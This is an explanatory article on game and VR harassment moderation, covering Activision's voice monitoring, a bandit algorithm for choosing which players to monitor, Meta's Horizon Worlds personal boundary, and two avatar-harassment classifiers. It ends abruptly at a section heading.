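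Activision should count every player it assigned, including those it penalised and those who left, or offenders leaving will look like better behaviour. It should also record how much people talk. Kicevski reports that in Modulate's study of Warzone in North America from December 2025 to February 2026, about 22% of players encountered supportive speech and 6% initiated some. If monitoring made players nervous about speaking, both shares would fall along with the abuse.

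## Choosing which players to monitor

ToxMod's triage scans every conversation it monitors, which costs a lot at scale even if each scan costs little. Three Caltech researchers, Jacob Morrier, Rafal Kocielnik and Michael Alvarez, tested whether a game could find most of the abuse while leaving most players unmonitored. Their paper, *Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Toxicity Detection in Competitive Online Video Games*, was later published as *Bandit Algorithms for Efficient Toxicity Detection in Competitive Online Video Games* (2025). Their algorithm chooses whom to monitor at the start of each match, before anyone has spoken.

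The data come from Team Deathmatch, the most popular multiplayer mode in Modern Warfare III, between 10 November and 10 December 2023. They cover 8.8 million players and 207,338,296 player-matches (one player in one match). ToxMod flagged speech in about 77,000 player-matches, or 0.0372%. A game that monitored players at random would have to check about 2,700 player-matches for each flagged one it found.

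### When monitoring is worth the cost

The researchers give each detected case a value of 1 and say that monitoring one player for one match costs c. If p is the probability that ToxMod would flag the player, the expected gain from monitoring is

p(1 − c) + (1 − p)(−c) = p − c.

Not monitoring a player has no cost or benefit, so the game should monitor the player only if p is greater than c. Suppose a studio would pay $1 to find a case and spends a tenth of a cent to monitor a player for one match. Then c is 0.001, and the studio should monitor only players with more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flag. The average player in the data has a much lower chance than that.

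### The LinUCB rule

The studio does not know p, especially just after a game's release, and it can learn p only by monitoring people. Statisticians call this a bandit problem, after a gambler who has to find out which slot machine pays best while playing them. The researchers used LinUCB, a method published in 2010 for recommending news articles. It describes each player by a list of numbers, x, and monitors the player if

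x′θ̂ + δ√(x′(X′X + I)⁻¹x) > c.

The first term, x′θ̂, is the estimated probability of a flag. θ̂ contains a weight for each characteristic, and the rule multiplies each characteristic by its weight and adds up the results. It calculates the weights from the player-matches it has already monitored, using ridge regression:

θ̂ = (X′X + I)⁻¹X′y.

Each row of X holds the characteristics of one earlier player-match, and y records whether ToxMod flagged it (1) or not (0). I is the identity matrix, which keeps the weights close to zero while there is little data.

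The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. The square root is large when the algorithm has monitored few similar players, and shrinks as it monitors more. The studio chooses δ, which sets how much weight the algorithm gives to learning compared with finding cases now.

This bonus is why LinUCB sometimes monitors players whose estimated risk is zero. In a simplified version with one characteristic, which is 1 for members of some group and 0 for everyone else, the square root equals 1/√(n + 1) after n monitored player-matches from the group. Suppose c is 0.0004, δ is 0.1 and none of the first 99 player-matches produced a flag. The estimate is zero, but the bonus is 0.1 × 1/10 = 0.01, far above the cost c, so monitoring continues. This is sensible, because 99 player-matches without a flag are very little evidence about an offence that occurs once in thousands of player-matches. If no flag ever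 appeared, the rule would stop monitoring the group after about 62,500 player-matches.

The algorithm updates its weights once a day, which takes much less computing than updating them after every match. The data contain an average of 6.7 million player-matches a day, so uncertainty about common types of player should mostly disappear within days. After that, the bonus matters mainly for players with unusual combinations of characteristics.

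### Friends and recent reports

LinUCB used eight characteristics, all available before the match. The researchers also ran a logistic regression on the whole dataset to see how each characteristic relates to the odds of a flag with the others held constant.

| Characteristic | Odds of a flag |
|---|---|
| At least one teammate from the player's party | 4.8 times as high |
| Share of teammates from the party | Twice as high at 100% as near 0% |
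| Reports against the player in the past 24 hours | 29% higher per report |
| Reports filed by the player in the past 24 hours | 3% higher per report |
| Skill level | Slightly higher for better players |
| Average skill gap with opponents | Slightly lower when the gap is larger |
| Average skill gap with teammates | No consistent effect |
| Matches already played in the session | No consistent effect |

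Playing with friends and having been reported recently both strongly predict abuse. A player whose teammates all belong to the same party has nearly ten times the odds of being abusive compared with somebody playing alone, and five recent reports multiply the odds by 3.5. These data do not clearly support earlier research's suggestion that players become more abusive during long sessions.

### What monitoring 30% finds

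The researchers compared LinUCB with two rules based on a player's past behaviour. One rule checks players at random and, once ToxMod has flagged someone, monitors that person in every later match. It performed better than the other rule at nearly every level of monitoring. The last two columns of the table below are calculated from the published detection rates.

| Player-matches monitored | Cases caught by LinUCB | Cases caught by past behaviour | Player-matches per case, LinUCB | Player-matches per case, past behaviour |
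|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 32.0% | 22.0% | 840 | 1,220 |
| 20% | 55.0% | 36.3% | 980 | 1,480 |
| 30% | 72.3% | 47.7% | 1,120 | 1,690 |
| 50% | 85.0% | 66.0% | 1,580 | 2,040 |
| 90% | 97.9% | 94.1% | 2,470 | 2,570 |

At a 30% monitoring rate, LinUCB monitors about 62.2 million player-matches and catches about 55,700 of the 77,000 flagged cases, while the past-behaviour rule catches about 36,800. If triage costs one cent per hour of audio, the lower of the two prices assumed earlier, monitoring 30% of 100 million hours a month instead of all of it would save $8.4 million a year.

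The benefit of monitoring more people then falls sharply. Expanding monitoring from 20% to 30% of players finds one more case for every 1,560 additional player-matches. Expanding it from 30% to 40% finds one for every 3,320, fewer than random checks of all players would find.

Parties probably explain this drop. In 34% of player-matches, the player had at least one teammate from the same party. The logistic regression implies that these player-matches produced roughly three-quarters of the flags, assuming that players in parties and solo players are otherwise similar. A studio could therefore monitor everyone who is playing with a friend and catch about 75% of cases, almost exactly what LinUCB achieves at the same level of monitoring. Neither of the study's comparison rules was this simple, so it is unclear how much the learning algorithm adds. (The study's linear regression implies a much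 weaker party effect at its printed scale, but one too weak to produce the detection rates above. The printed scale is probably wrong by a factor of ten.)

The researchers conclude that abuse depends heavily on context and is not just the habit of a few individuals. Modulate's *What is Proactive Voice Moderation?*, however, attributes the vast majority of toxicity to repeat offenders who make up no more than 5% of users. *Challenges in moderating disruptive player behavior in online competitive action games* (2024), another study by Caltech and Activision, cites evidence that disruptive behaviour in games is much less concentrated in particular people than toxicity on social media.

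The experiment is a weak test of this question, because the past-behaviour rule has to catch players before it can use their history. ToxMod flagged fewer than 1% of players during the month, so monitoring known offenders would have used little of the 30% monitoring budget. Nearly all of it must have gone on random checks, which alone would catch just under 30% of cases. The other 18 percentage points or so came from continuing to monitor the few known offenders. A record of abuse is very informative, but few players have one. A rule that combined history with context would probably do better than either alone, and the researchers suggest adding past moderation actions to the model.

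### Limits of replaying old matches

ToxMod had monitored every player-match in the dataset, so the researchers could replay the month, reveal ToxMod's results only for the players the algorithm chose, and count the cases it missed. But these counts are only as accurate as ToxMod's flags. If ToxMod catches 70% of real violations, and the ones it misses are spread evenly, LinUCB at 30% monitoring would find only 51% of all real violations.

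False flags could matter even more because real cases are so rare. If ToxMod wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless player-matches, about 20,700 of the 77,000 flags would be false. LinUCB would receive the same reward for a false flag as for a correct one, so it would learn to select the kinds of players who trigger false flags.

A replay also cannot show how players would have behaved with less monitoring. Activision was already muting offenders during the month. If it had monitored only 30% of player-matches, some of those offenders would have kept talking and other players might have copied them, so there would have been more abuse to find. Players who figured out the selection method could also avoid being selected, most simply by playing alone.

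The results come from one game mode, in English, during the month after launch. ToxMod flagged players in about one match in 2,700, compared with one in 400 in the Warzone data from earlier that autumn. Monitoring may cost much less per case detected in Warzone, and the best predictors may differ there.

### Is it fair to monitor people by prediction?

At 30% monitoring, about 145 million player-matches go unanalysed, a large gain in privacy. Pappas makes a different privacy argument for ToxMod's triage. According to Olaizola Rosenblat, he compares it to parents at a playground who let their children explore but step in at signs of danger. Triage responds to what a player does, whereas LinUCB does not monitor most players at all and selects the others because people with similar characteristics have caused trouble. Even at 30% monitoring, 99.9% of the player-matches LinUCB selects contain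 no flagged speech.

Only monitored players can receive false alarms or automatic mutes, although monitoring itself isn't a penalty. Two people who shout the same slur could have very different chances of being muted because one is playing with a friend. People who encounter an offender who is playing alone also get less protection. This gap is serious for threats and grooming, where one missed case can do great harm. A studio using this method would still need player reports and would be wise to keep a separate check for threats and grooming.

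The focus on parties may also misdirect monitoring, since a related study by Morrier and colleagues suggests that some flagged speech among friends is banter. LinUCB gives every flag the same value, whether it is for swearing among friends or racist abuse of a stranger. Activision could instead assign a higher reward to flags for severe abuse or abuse that strangers hear.

Using the reports a player has filed is harder to defend. The researchers included them because people who encounter abuse are more likely to become abusive themselves. But somebody who files ten reports in a day has about 39% higher odds of a flag, so using the reporting tool, as Activision encourages players to do, could make a victim more likely to be monitored. The effect is small enough that a studio could probably drop this predictor without missing many cases.

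Predictive systems can also create a feedback loop, in which monitoring players more raises their scores and leads to still more monitoring. LinUCB has some protection against this because it estimates how often monitored players are flagged, so monitoring a group more does not automatically raise the group's score. Adding a count of past flags to reflect players' histories would weaken that protection. If two players offend equally often but the system monitors one of them twice as much, that player will collect about twice as many flags and appear more dangerous.

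A small random sample would help detect such errors. Randomly monitoring 1% of player-matches would have covered about 2.1 million and found around 770 flagged cases, enough to estimate the overall rate to within about 7%. Without such a sample, Activision could not keep publishing meaningful figures on exposure, because a change in whom it monitored could look like a change in behaviour.

### Malicious reports

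Players could manipulate the selection by filing false reports. In the study's linear regression, the same type of model that LinUCB uses, one report in the past day adds more to a player's score than having a friend on the team. A few false reports could therefore get an innocent solo player monitored. The most-reported player in the data received 153 reports in 24 hours.

Most reports do not lead to action, even when moderators review them. *Challenges in moderating disruptive player behavior in online competitive action games* found that moderators reviewed about 14% of reports from one week of Modern Warfare II in February 2023 and considered about 8% of those actionable. The reports covered cheating and offensive usernames as well as chat. Many of the rest were probably honest mistakes or differences of opinion. *Exploring Cyberbullying and Other Toxic Behavior in Team Competition Online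 Games* (2015) examined millions of reports from the game League of Legends and found that players reported allies and enemies differently, and that views of what counted as toxic varied between cultures.

Under Activision's *Call of Duty Security and Enforcement Policy*, players who knowingly file false reports can temporarily lose the ability to report others. According to VideoGamer's *Activision warns Call of Duty players spam reporting hackers won't result in bans*, Activision says its system acknowledges only the first cheating report and limits the effect of repeats. Activision had also recently banned more than 8,000 accounts for spam reporting. Limiting repeats keeps one person from gaining much by filing the same complaint ten times, but if the limit applies to each reporter separately, ten friends could still file one report each. Counting only one report per party would make this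 harder. If false reports became common, LinUCB would learn to give all reports less weight, which would protect innocent players but also make genuine reports less useful.

### Later work and use in live games

The researchers designed the algorithm to be easy to use in a live game, but there is no public sign that Activision has adopted it. Mark F., writing for Modulate in September 2025, recommended strategic over universal monitoring but named no game that selects players this way. Call of Duty's November 2025 progress report, *Player Safety & Positive Play*, describes automated detection and player reports but does not mention using predictions to choose which players to monitor.

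Later papers from the Caltech collaboration address other parts of moderation. Kocielnik, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Online Moderation in Competitive Action Games*, examined how the speed and severity of penalties affect players' behaviour. Schurger-Foy, Kocielnik and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Aware Toxicity Detection in Game Chat*, used player and team information to improve detection in typed chat, with only about 100 labelled matches. Outside gaming, *Control-Theoretic Content Moderation* (2026) treats moderation as a series of decisions that a platform adjusts after seeing their effects. That approach could account for the changes in behaviour that a replay leaves out, but its evidence so far comes from simulations. It also concerns which interventions to use, not which players to monitor.

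## Personal boundaries in virtual reality

LinUCB selects players for monitoring by predicting who will misbehave, whereas a personal boundary applies the same rule to everybody. The boundary either keeps other avatars a set distance away or hides them when they come too close. The software measures only the distance between avatars, not what their users say or intend. The best-known boundary is the one in Horizon Worlds, Meta's social VR platform.

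### The Horizon Worlds incident

In late 2021, a woman testing Horizon Worlds wrote to its other users that someone had groped her avatar within a minute of her arrival in the platform's plaza, before she had spoken. She wrote that other people there supported it, and that a guide, an experienced user whom the company had trained and certified, moved far across the map without saying anything. She reported and eventually blocked the groper. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, republished her post in full.

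The company gave The Verge a different account, saying she had not used the safety features, including blocking. Her post contradicts this, unless the company meant only that she did not block anyone during the groping itself. She asked for "a personal bubble that will force people away from my avatar". She also wanted to be able to attach her own recording to a report, and wanted guides to be either able to remove someone at once or trained to respond.

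On 4 February 2022, Meta added a boundary to Horizon Worlds and to Horizon Venues, its app for live events. Sharma (2022) announced a gap of almost four feet between avatars in *Introducing a Personal Boundary for Horizon Worlds and Venues* and did not mention the tester. Meta had already made an avatar's hands disappear when they entered another user's personal space. The new boundary also kept the rest of the body away, and at first users could not turn it off, according to Engadget's *Meta gives you more control over personal boundaries in Horizon Worlds*.

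Meta made the boundary adjustable less than six weeks later. Its help page *Understand the personal boundary setting in worlds* lists the later defaults by age.

| Version | Whom the boundary keeps away by default | What users can change |
|---|---|---|
| February 2022 | Everyone | Nothing |
| March 2022 | People the user doesn't know | They can apply it to strangers, everyone or nobody |
| December 2023 | People the user doesn't know | Same choices; avatars fade faster and high fives are easier |
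| Help page, ages 13 and over | People the user doesn't know | Same choices |
| Help page, ages 10 to 12 | Everyone | Nothing |

ConnectSafely's *Parent and Guardian Guide to Meta Horizon Worlds* confirms that neither children in the youngest group nor their parents can switch off the boundary. According to the help page, phone users can stand close to one another, but the boundary keeps a space between VR users and others.

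Meta has described the exception for friends in two ways. In March 2022, the boundary applied to people whom the user did not follow back, while the help page refers to people who do not follow the user back. If a stranger turned off their own boundary and then followed a target, the target's boundary would stay up under the 2022 wording until she chose to follow the stranger, but it might not under a literal reading of the help page. Meta probably means that the two people have to follow each other, in which case the target's boundary would stay up.

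### What remains in 2026

Meta now treats Horizon Worlds mainly as a platform for phones. In March 2026 it told Quest owners that it would remove the Horizon Worlds app from their headsets after 15 June. Days later Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, partly reversed the decision. Worlds built with the older, Unity-based software would stay available in VR "for the foreseeable future", according to UploadVR's *Meta Backtracks, Will Keep Horizon Worlds VR Support "For Existing Games"*.

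However, Sutrich, in *Horizon Worlds is officially dead on VR*, quotes Meta's notice that users would no longer be able to build, publish or update VR worlds from 15 June. Luna (2026), in *Meta Removing Worlds From Horizon Mobile App, May Rebrand As Meta VR*, reported in November that most phone worlds would move to a new app called Horizon Create, and described no further change to the decision on VR. The boundary therefore remains in VR only in worlds built before then. Meta has announced no new rules for those worlds, so the help page's settings presumably still apply there.

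### The geometry of a boundary

Meta's boundary began as a circle around each avatar with a radius of two virtual feet, according to Engadget's *Meta adds 'personal boundaries' to Horizon Worlds and Venues to fight harassment*. If two avatars stand at (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂) on the floor, the distance between them is

d = √((x₁ − x₂)² + (y₁ − y₂)²),

and their circles touch when d = 2 + 2 = 4 feet, or about 1.2 metres. Research cited by Xie, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Personal Space in Social Virtual Worlds*, puts personal space in virtual environments at a radius of about one metre. A stranger at Meta's limit therefore stands just outside the area that most people would consider their own.

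Adding the two radii stopped making sense once users could choose their settings. If one user had switched the boundary off, the sum would be 0 + 2 = 2 feet, and the other user would lose half the protection. Meta applies the stricter of the two settings instead. If D₁ and D₂ are the gaps that the two users' settings require, the boundary takes effect when

d < max(D₁, D₂).

Either person can insist on the gap, and both have to agree to close it.

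When somebody reaches the limit in Horizon Worlds, the system halts their forward movement. There is no visible barrier and no vibration, so the target may never learn that anyone tried to rush at them, as PC Gamer's *Meta's solution to VR creepers* pointed out. Meta has not published its formula, but a game can stop an approach without freezing the person in place by cancelling only the part of the movement that brings the avatars closer. If v is the person's velocity and u is an arrow of length one pointing at the other avatar, the new velocity is

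v′ = v − (v·u)u

whenever v·u is positive. Someone moving at 4 feet per second, at 60° to the line between the avatars, would lose the 2 feet per second that closed the gap and keep about 3.5 feet per second sideways.

Sliding sideways would not get an avatar past another one standing in the middle of an ordinary doorway, though. It would have to pass at least four feet to one side, so the doorway would need to be at least eight feet wide. Engadget reported that Meta told The Verge avatars could still move past each other and nobody would get stuck in a corner or doorway. Avatars must therefore be able to come closer than four feet in some situations, although Meta has not explained when.

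Stopping an avatar has another limit in VR, because the software can ignore a push on a joystick but can't prevent the person wearing the headset from leaning forward or taking a real step. A system can deal with this by fading the intruder's avatar from the target's view. ENGAGE's *Personal boundaries* describes a design that only hides avatars. If the session host switches the feature on, two avatars that come close become invisible to each other. This keeps users from obstructing each other, but other people in the session may still see both avatars.

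### Speed without judgement

Checking a distance takes almost no time. A headset that redraws the scene 72 times a second could check the distance between avatars at every redraw, or about every 14 milliseconds. Most of the delay would come from the network. A stranger moving at 4.5 feet per second, whose position arrived 100 milliseconds late, would get about five inches too close before the boundary took effect. Roblox's voice classifier, by comparison, can't score a sentence until the speaker finishes it.

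The drawback of this speed is that a boundary stops everyone. Suppose that 10,000 strangers come within four feet of someone and 100 of them intend harassment. A boundary that is always on stops all 10,000. Judged as a classifier, it has 100% recall, a 100% false positive rate and 1% precision. These numbers would be unacceptable for a ban, but they are tolerable here because the 9,900 innocent people lose only the chance to stand closer, and none of them gets a warning or a record. A company that wants to punish offenders needs a detector that judges behaviour, so it has to accept some delay and errors.

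### Bubbles, blocking and trust ranks

Xie and colleagues list VRChat, Rec Room, Horizon Worlds and Spatial among the platforms with safety bubbles. In general, they write, a bubble makes an intruding avatar invisible and inaudible without restricting anyone's movement. Horizon Worlds does not fully fit this description, because its boundary stops the intruder's movement and Meta has not announced that it also mutes them. Companies therefore use similar names for tools that work differently.

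| Platform and tool | What triggers it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon Worlds, personal boundary | Distance | Stops the approach and fades avatars |
| ENGAGE, personal boundaries | Distance, if the host has switched it on | Hides the two avatars from each other |
| Horizon Worlds, blocking | A user's decision | Turns the blocked person into a featureless grey avatar; neither hears the other |
| Roblox, blocking | A user's decision | Blocks the person but leaves the avatar visible |
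| VRChat, safety settings | The other person's trust rank | Can mute the voice and hide the avatar |

Meta also prevents a blocked person from searching for, messaging or inviting the user who blocked them. The grey figure has an advantage over complete invisibility, because a target who cannot see a harasser cannot tell whether that person is still there. For a similar reason, according to the Cato Institute, blocking in Horizon Worlds before the boundary existed left the two people able to see each other's name tags.

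VRroom's *Calibrate Your Personal Safety Bubble On Rec Room*, an undated guide for PlayStation VR players, describes Rec Room's bubble as adjustable. Xie and colleagues add that Rec Room let users block someone with a hand gesture and kept the two apart in later sessions. Blocking with a gesture is much faster than using a menu.

VRChat gives each account a trust rank and lets users decide how people of each rank appear to them, at any distance. For example, a user can mute all newcomers and replace their avatars with a plain one. The VRChat Wiki's *Trust and Safety* calls these settings one of the first lines of protection when meeting new people. Unlike a personal boundary, they can silence a stranger across the room. But they also silence friendly newcomers, and they don't affect an abuser with a high rank unless the user restricts that rank too.

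### Where distance fails

A four-foot boundary would have prevented the groping of the Horizon Worlds tester, but it would not have stopped bystanders from supporting the groper. Users on these platforms can hear each other from much further than four feet away, see a sexual gesture from across a room, and throw objects without approaching anyone. A stalker can also follow someone from place to place without crossing the boundary.

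If a bubble hides an intruder only from the target, everyone else may still see the intruder simulate a sexual act. Xie and colleagues warn that this can humiliate the target socially, and that the target may know the harassment is continuing without being able to see it. Hiding the intruder from bystanders as well would avoid this, but then nobody could witness the harassment.

The boundary also gets in the way of people who want to be close. In the first version, two users had to stretch out their arms to high-five each other, and the gap made it awkward to fist-bump or pose together for a picture. Both of Meta's later changes were partly meant to make friendly gestures easier. The boundary also interferes with handing someone an object. Xie and colleagues note that people may switch the protection off if it disrupts too many ordinary interactions, which would leave them exposed to the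 few hostile ones.

Finally, harassers can use boundaries to trap someone. If a boundary always blocks movement into the gap, three people could trap a fourth even in open space. If they stood evenly spaced around the target, four feet away, they would be about 6.9 feet apart, but the target would need eight feet to pass between any two of them while staying four feet from both. In a corner, fewer people would be enough. Under Meta's rule for pairs, the target could not escape by turning off her own boundary, because the harassers' stricter settings would still apply. Platforms can solve this by letting avatars pass through each other in such cases, or by hiding them instead of stopping them.

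### Who should have to act

Sharma defended the original, compulsory boundary as a way to set norms of behaviour in a new medium. *Personal Bubble Setting*, by the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a US group that campaigns against antisemitism and other hatred, goes further. It advises companies to build in a bubble before harassment becomes a problem and to require both users' consent to physical interaction. Meta's rule for pairs comes close to requiring mutual consent, but a user who switches the boundary off consents in advance to everyone, including strangers.

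The best argument for having the boundary on from the start is that people can more easily turn it off when they are calm than turn it on while being harassed. Meta's default already lets friends stand close if they follow each other. A target with no boundary has to find the right control while somebody is groping her avatar. She may also freeze, since research cited by Xie and colleagues found that social threats in VR can slow people's heart rates and reduce their movement. Some disabled users may find a quick gesture difficult at any time.

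Blocking can be hard even for people who react quickly. In a 2024 study with 27 participants, S.B., Sabir and Das found that VR users struggled to pick out the person they wanted to block in a crowd. Participants also complained that the controls did not remove harassers from the environment. Blackwell and colleagues describe the physical and emotional labour targets then face in documenting and reporting abuse. In *Safeguarding children from harassment in social VR* (2026), Fiani concluded that existing tools put the responsibility on the child, and called for tools that children can reach quickly and use discreetly.

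The Cato Institute drew a different lesson from the Horizon Worlds incident. In its view, the case showed the limits of top-down moderation, because blocking stopped the harm while the company's own guide failed to step in. It argued that the people closest to the abuse can respond best and should not have to wait for a moderator. It also cited a 1993 case in which a user committed a series of virtual sexual assaults in LambdaMOO, a text-based virtual world. The community deliberated without result until a programmer banned him. LambdaMOO later introduced a command that let ordinary users temporarily remove troublemakers.

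When the bubble was only a proposal, Cato feared that solid avatars would block doorways and trap people, as they had long done in multiplayer games. It preferred the tools Horizon Worlds already had, which let avatars pass through one another and let users block each other or retreat to a "safe zone" and vanish from their surroundings.

If avatars can move past each other, as Meta says, the objection about trapping does not hold. The argument about blocking is less convincing. Tanya Basu had already argued in MIT Technology Review that leaving protection to users was unfair and did not work. Cato was right that her article relied too heavily on the claim that the tester had not used the safety tools. But by the tester's account, she blocked the groper only after the groping, and she still asked for a bubble after using the tool that Cato favoured.

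Cato's case against waiting for moderators is stronger, and it is also a good argument for a boundary, which needs no moderator. Adults in Horizon Worlds have been able to turn the boundary off since March 2022, so the two sides now disagree mainly about the default setting. Keeping only strangers away by default seems right, because people who dislike the setting can easily change it, while people who need it may have only seconds to act. The lock for children aged 10 to 12 is harder to reconcile with Cato's view, since it gives them and their parents no choice. It also protects only children who have given their real age.

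### The Bamberg experiment

Xie and colleagues tested whether such tools would make people more willing to use a virtual world. They recruited 195 adults through a German consumer panel in February and March 2025. The participants were aged 20 to 80, and 54% were women. In the full sample, 41% had used a VR headset and 24% owned one.

Each participant watched one of three two-minute videos, chosen at random, with 65 people in each group. The researchers made the videos in Roblox, from the viewpoint of a user at a crowded virtual concert. A stranger comes uncomfortably close, blocks the user's view, follows the user across the dance floor and insists on becoming friends. In the first video, the user has no safety feature and leaves the virtual world to escape. In the second, a bubble hides the stranger, who asks for permission to become visible. The user grants it, then revokes it when the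 harassment begins. In the third, the user blocks the stranger. The second and third videos end with the user enjoying the concert again.

Participants then rated the virtual world on six questions, each with a scale from 1 to 5.

| Average rating | No feature | Bubble | Blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 2.40 | 3.29 | 3.00 |
| Safety | 2.82 | 3.62 | 3.25 |
| Reliability in preventing unwanted closeness | 3.09 | 3.92 | 3.17 |
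| Control over who could approach | 2.69 | 3.62 | 3.37 |
| Satisfaction with the solution | 3.25 | 4.15 | 4.34 |
| Intention to use the virtual world | 2.80 | 3.45 | 3.23 |

The bubble scored significantly higher than no feature on all six questions. Blocking did so on four, but not on safety (p = 0.135) or reliability (p = 0.940). The bubble and blocking differed significantly only on reliability (p = 0.001). The researchers think blocking scored lower on reliability because it can begin only after an invasion.

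The two tools may still differ on the other questions, even though the differences there were not significant. On safety, the bubble scored 0.37 points higher than blocking, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.05 to 0.79, based on the published averages and standard deviations. The true difference could be close to zero or almost as large as the bubble's lead over having no feature. A larger sample would be needed to find out.

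The comparison with no feature is less informative than it looks. People in that group saw the user flee and log out, then answered questions about how satisfied they were with "running away and logging out". They were unlikely to prefer this to staying at the concert. Most major platforms already offer blocking, so companies need to know whether a bubble adds anything to it. The experiment found a clear benefit over blocking only for perceived reliability.

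The bubble in the video was also very different from Meta's boundary. Its radius was 15 Roblox units, 2.4 times the height of the participant's 6.25-unit avatar. For someone 1.7 metres tall, that would be about 4.1 metres, more than three times Meta's original gap. The bubble hid and silenced the stranger, whereas Meta's boundary stops the stranger from coming closer. It also let the user grant and withdraw permission for one person. People who liked this version might not like a smaller boundary that leaves a harasser visible and audible.

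The researchers chose a mild invasion, shown on an ordinary screen, to avoid distressing participants. In a headset, embodiment would probably make the same approach seem more threatening, and both the protection and its inconveniences might matter more. The videos also did not show users learning the settings or the bubble disrupting a handshake. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that Germans may value personal space more than people in some other countries.

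### What users choose in practice

Experienced users seem to rely more on blocking than on bubbles. Weerasinghe, Macdonald and colleagues (2025) studied the adoption and effectiveness of safety tools in social VR in *Beyond Mute and Block*. Xie and colleagues class the study as a retrospective survey, in which users describe past experiences. They report that many users treated blocking as the normal response to harassment and considered it simple, quick and effective, especially against verbal abuse. Users already knew blocking from games and social media, and could see at once that it had worked. Bubbles were less common because fewer users were familiar with them.

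This is consistent with the Bamberg results, because those participants had just watched a two-minute demonstration of a bubble, whereas many users surveyed by Weerasinghe and colleagues may never have found the setting. If unfamiliarity is the main reason people don't use bubbles, a boundary that is on by default would protect many who would not have switched it on themselves. According to the survey, people protected in advance can also miss encounters they would have enjoyed. But because blocking always comes after the first offence, relying on it can reinforce the belief that harassment in VR is inevitable.

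A retrospective survey depends on what people remember and can easily miss users who left a platform because of harassment. The Bamberg experiment avoided both problems but measured reactions to a video. A company would have to compare incidents with and without a boundary to find out how much harassment it prevents. Meta had an opportunity to do this in March 2022, when it let users switch the boundary off, but its announcements give no figures on harassment before or after the change. Comparing users who kept the boundary with those who removed it would be misleading, because people who had suffered harassment were probably more likely to keep it. Meta could instead have introduced the new choices in a random selection of worlds first and counted reports of unwanted touching in those worlds and the others.

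## Detecting physical harassment between avatars

A personal boundary stops a friendly stranger and a groper at the same distance. To warn or remove only the groper, a platform needs a classifier that can tell their movements apart. *HardenVR* (Wang, Zhou et al., 2024) describes a classifier that uses avatar positions and controller button presses. *HarassGuard* (Lee, Kim et al., 2026) describes one that uses video of the avatars instead, because motion data can reveal who someone is.

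### HardenVR: positions and buttons

Wang and colleagues ran their own copy of Mozilla Hubs, an open-source social VR platform, and recruited 22 students and staff from a university. The participants met in 14 groups of two to four, wore Quest 2 headsets and performed a list of assigned acts. Eight counted as harassment: pinching, punching, pushing, slapping, grabbing, pointing at someone, giving a thumbs-down and hooking a finger. Waving, hugging, shaking hands and making the "OK" sign counted as friendly or neutral. The sessions produced more than 20,000 samples, with about one harassing act for every five ordinary ones.

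At each moment the system stores 42 numbers about each user. Six give the avatar's position and orientation, 20 describe the two hands, and 16 record the state of the controller buttons. A transformer, the type of neural network that most language models use, processes a short window of these numbers and classifies the act. To save computation, the system first groups avatars that are close together instead of comparing everyone in the room with everyone else.

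HardenVR was right 98.26% of the time. The best of three existing models for recognising human activity scored 83.04% after training on the same data. Those models were designed to recognise one person's actions, while HardenVR also learns from people's positions relative to each other. In one of the researchers' examples, the system correctly labels a handshake between two users, but labels it a slap if one user's hand accidentally lands on the other's face. The system uses relative position as intended, but it can't distinguish a slap from an accident during a handshake.

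The result depends heavily on button data. Wang and colleagues tested all seven combinations of the three types of data, and the four that included button data did better than the other three. A punch and a slap can follow almost the same path through the air, and the buttons show whether the hand is a fist. But the study also prescribed a combination of buttons for most of the harassing gestures, which made them artificially easier to identify. Real users may rest their fingers differently, and those who use hand tracking instead of controllers produce no button data.

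The labels also simplify what harassment is. All hugs in the data are labelled friendly or neutral, although a hug from a stranger who ignores a refusal would be harassment on most platforms. A thumbs-down is always labelled harassment, even though friends use the gesture to complain about a film. The researchers deliberately started with less controversial behaviour. Their 98% result therefore measures how well the system recognises gestures, which is easier than recognising when a gesture is unwanted.

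### HarassGuard: six frames and a prompt

Lee and colleagues recruited 14 people aged 18 to 34 and had them take turns as attacker and victim in four virtual rooms. In the communication room, people talked and looked for playing cards. Two other rooms had games, one with a hammer and one with a slingshot. The fourth had a climbing wall and no harassment. Attackers had to follow set definitions of harassment and commit only one type at a time. Everyone used the same human-shaped avatar.

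The researchers discarded two participants' recordings because walls or tables hid most of the action. They also removed recordings of more than two people, which had confused the vision models. They cut the remaining 825 videos, from 12 people, into 3,408 ten-second clips.

| Class | Acts | Clips | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive behaviour | Punching, slapping, hitting with an object | 1,408 | 41.3% |
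| Personal space violation | Pushing one's face close to someone, following | 880 | 25.8% |
| Disruptive behaviour | Blocking someone's way | 304 | 8.9% |
| Benign behaviour | Talking, playing, walking | 816 | 23.9% |

None of these classes is specific to groping, which both Jordan Belamire and the Horizon Worlds tester reported. Groping requires coming close to another avatar, so the system might flag it as a violation of personal space, but the study did not test this.

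HarassGuard takes six frames from each clip and sends them with written instructions to a vision-language model, which accepts images and text and replies in text. The instructions tell the model to judge only what avatars do to other avatars. They define each kind of harassment and list questions to consider in order, such as whether one avatar strikes or follows another. If the model is uncertain, it is told to choose "benign". The model returns a label and a short reason. Lee and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, which they fine-tuned on 200 clips. Newer models may do considerably better.

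Six frames in ten seconds are 1.7 to 2 seconds apart, so a single punch that lasts half a second has only a 25% to 30% chance of appearing in at least one of them. Attackers in the study could keep punching for the whole clip, and repeated punching is much easier to catch than one quick slap.

The table compares HarassGuard with two models that Lee and colleagues trained for the purpose. One combines older types of neural network (LSTM/CNN) to analyse sequences, and the other is a video transformer. The first row shows the score for always giving the most common answer.

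| Model | Training clips | Accuracy, harassment or not | Accuracy, four classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most common answer | None | 76.1% | 41.3% |
| LSTM/CNN | 1,115 | 77.0% | 43.0% |
| Video transformer | 1,115 | 88.0% | 70.6% |
| GPT-4o before fine-tuning, best prompt | None | 81.5% | 54.7% |
| HarassGuard, best prompt | 200 | 88.09% | 68.85% |

HarassGuard matched the video transformer on the simpler task with less than a fifth of the training clips. This is an advantage because recording people as they act out harassment is slow and unpleasant. HarassGuard was slightly worse on the four-class task, and it needed a different prompt for each task to reach these scores. Confusing one class with another matters if the platform wants different penalties for punching someone and for standing in their way.

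### Why 88% accuracy is a poor result

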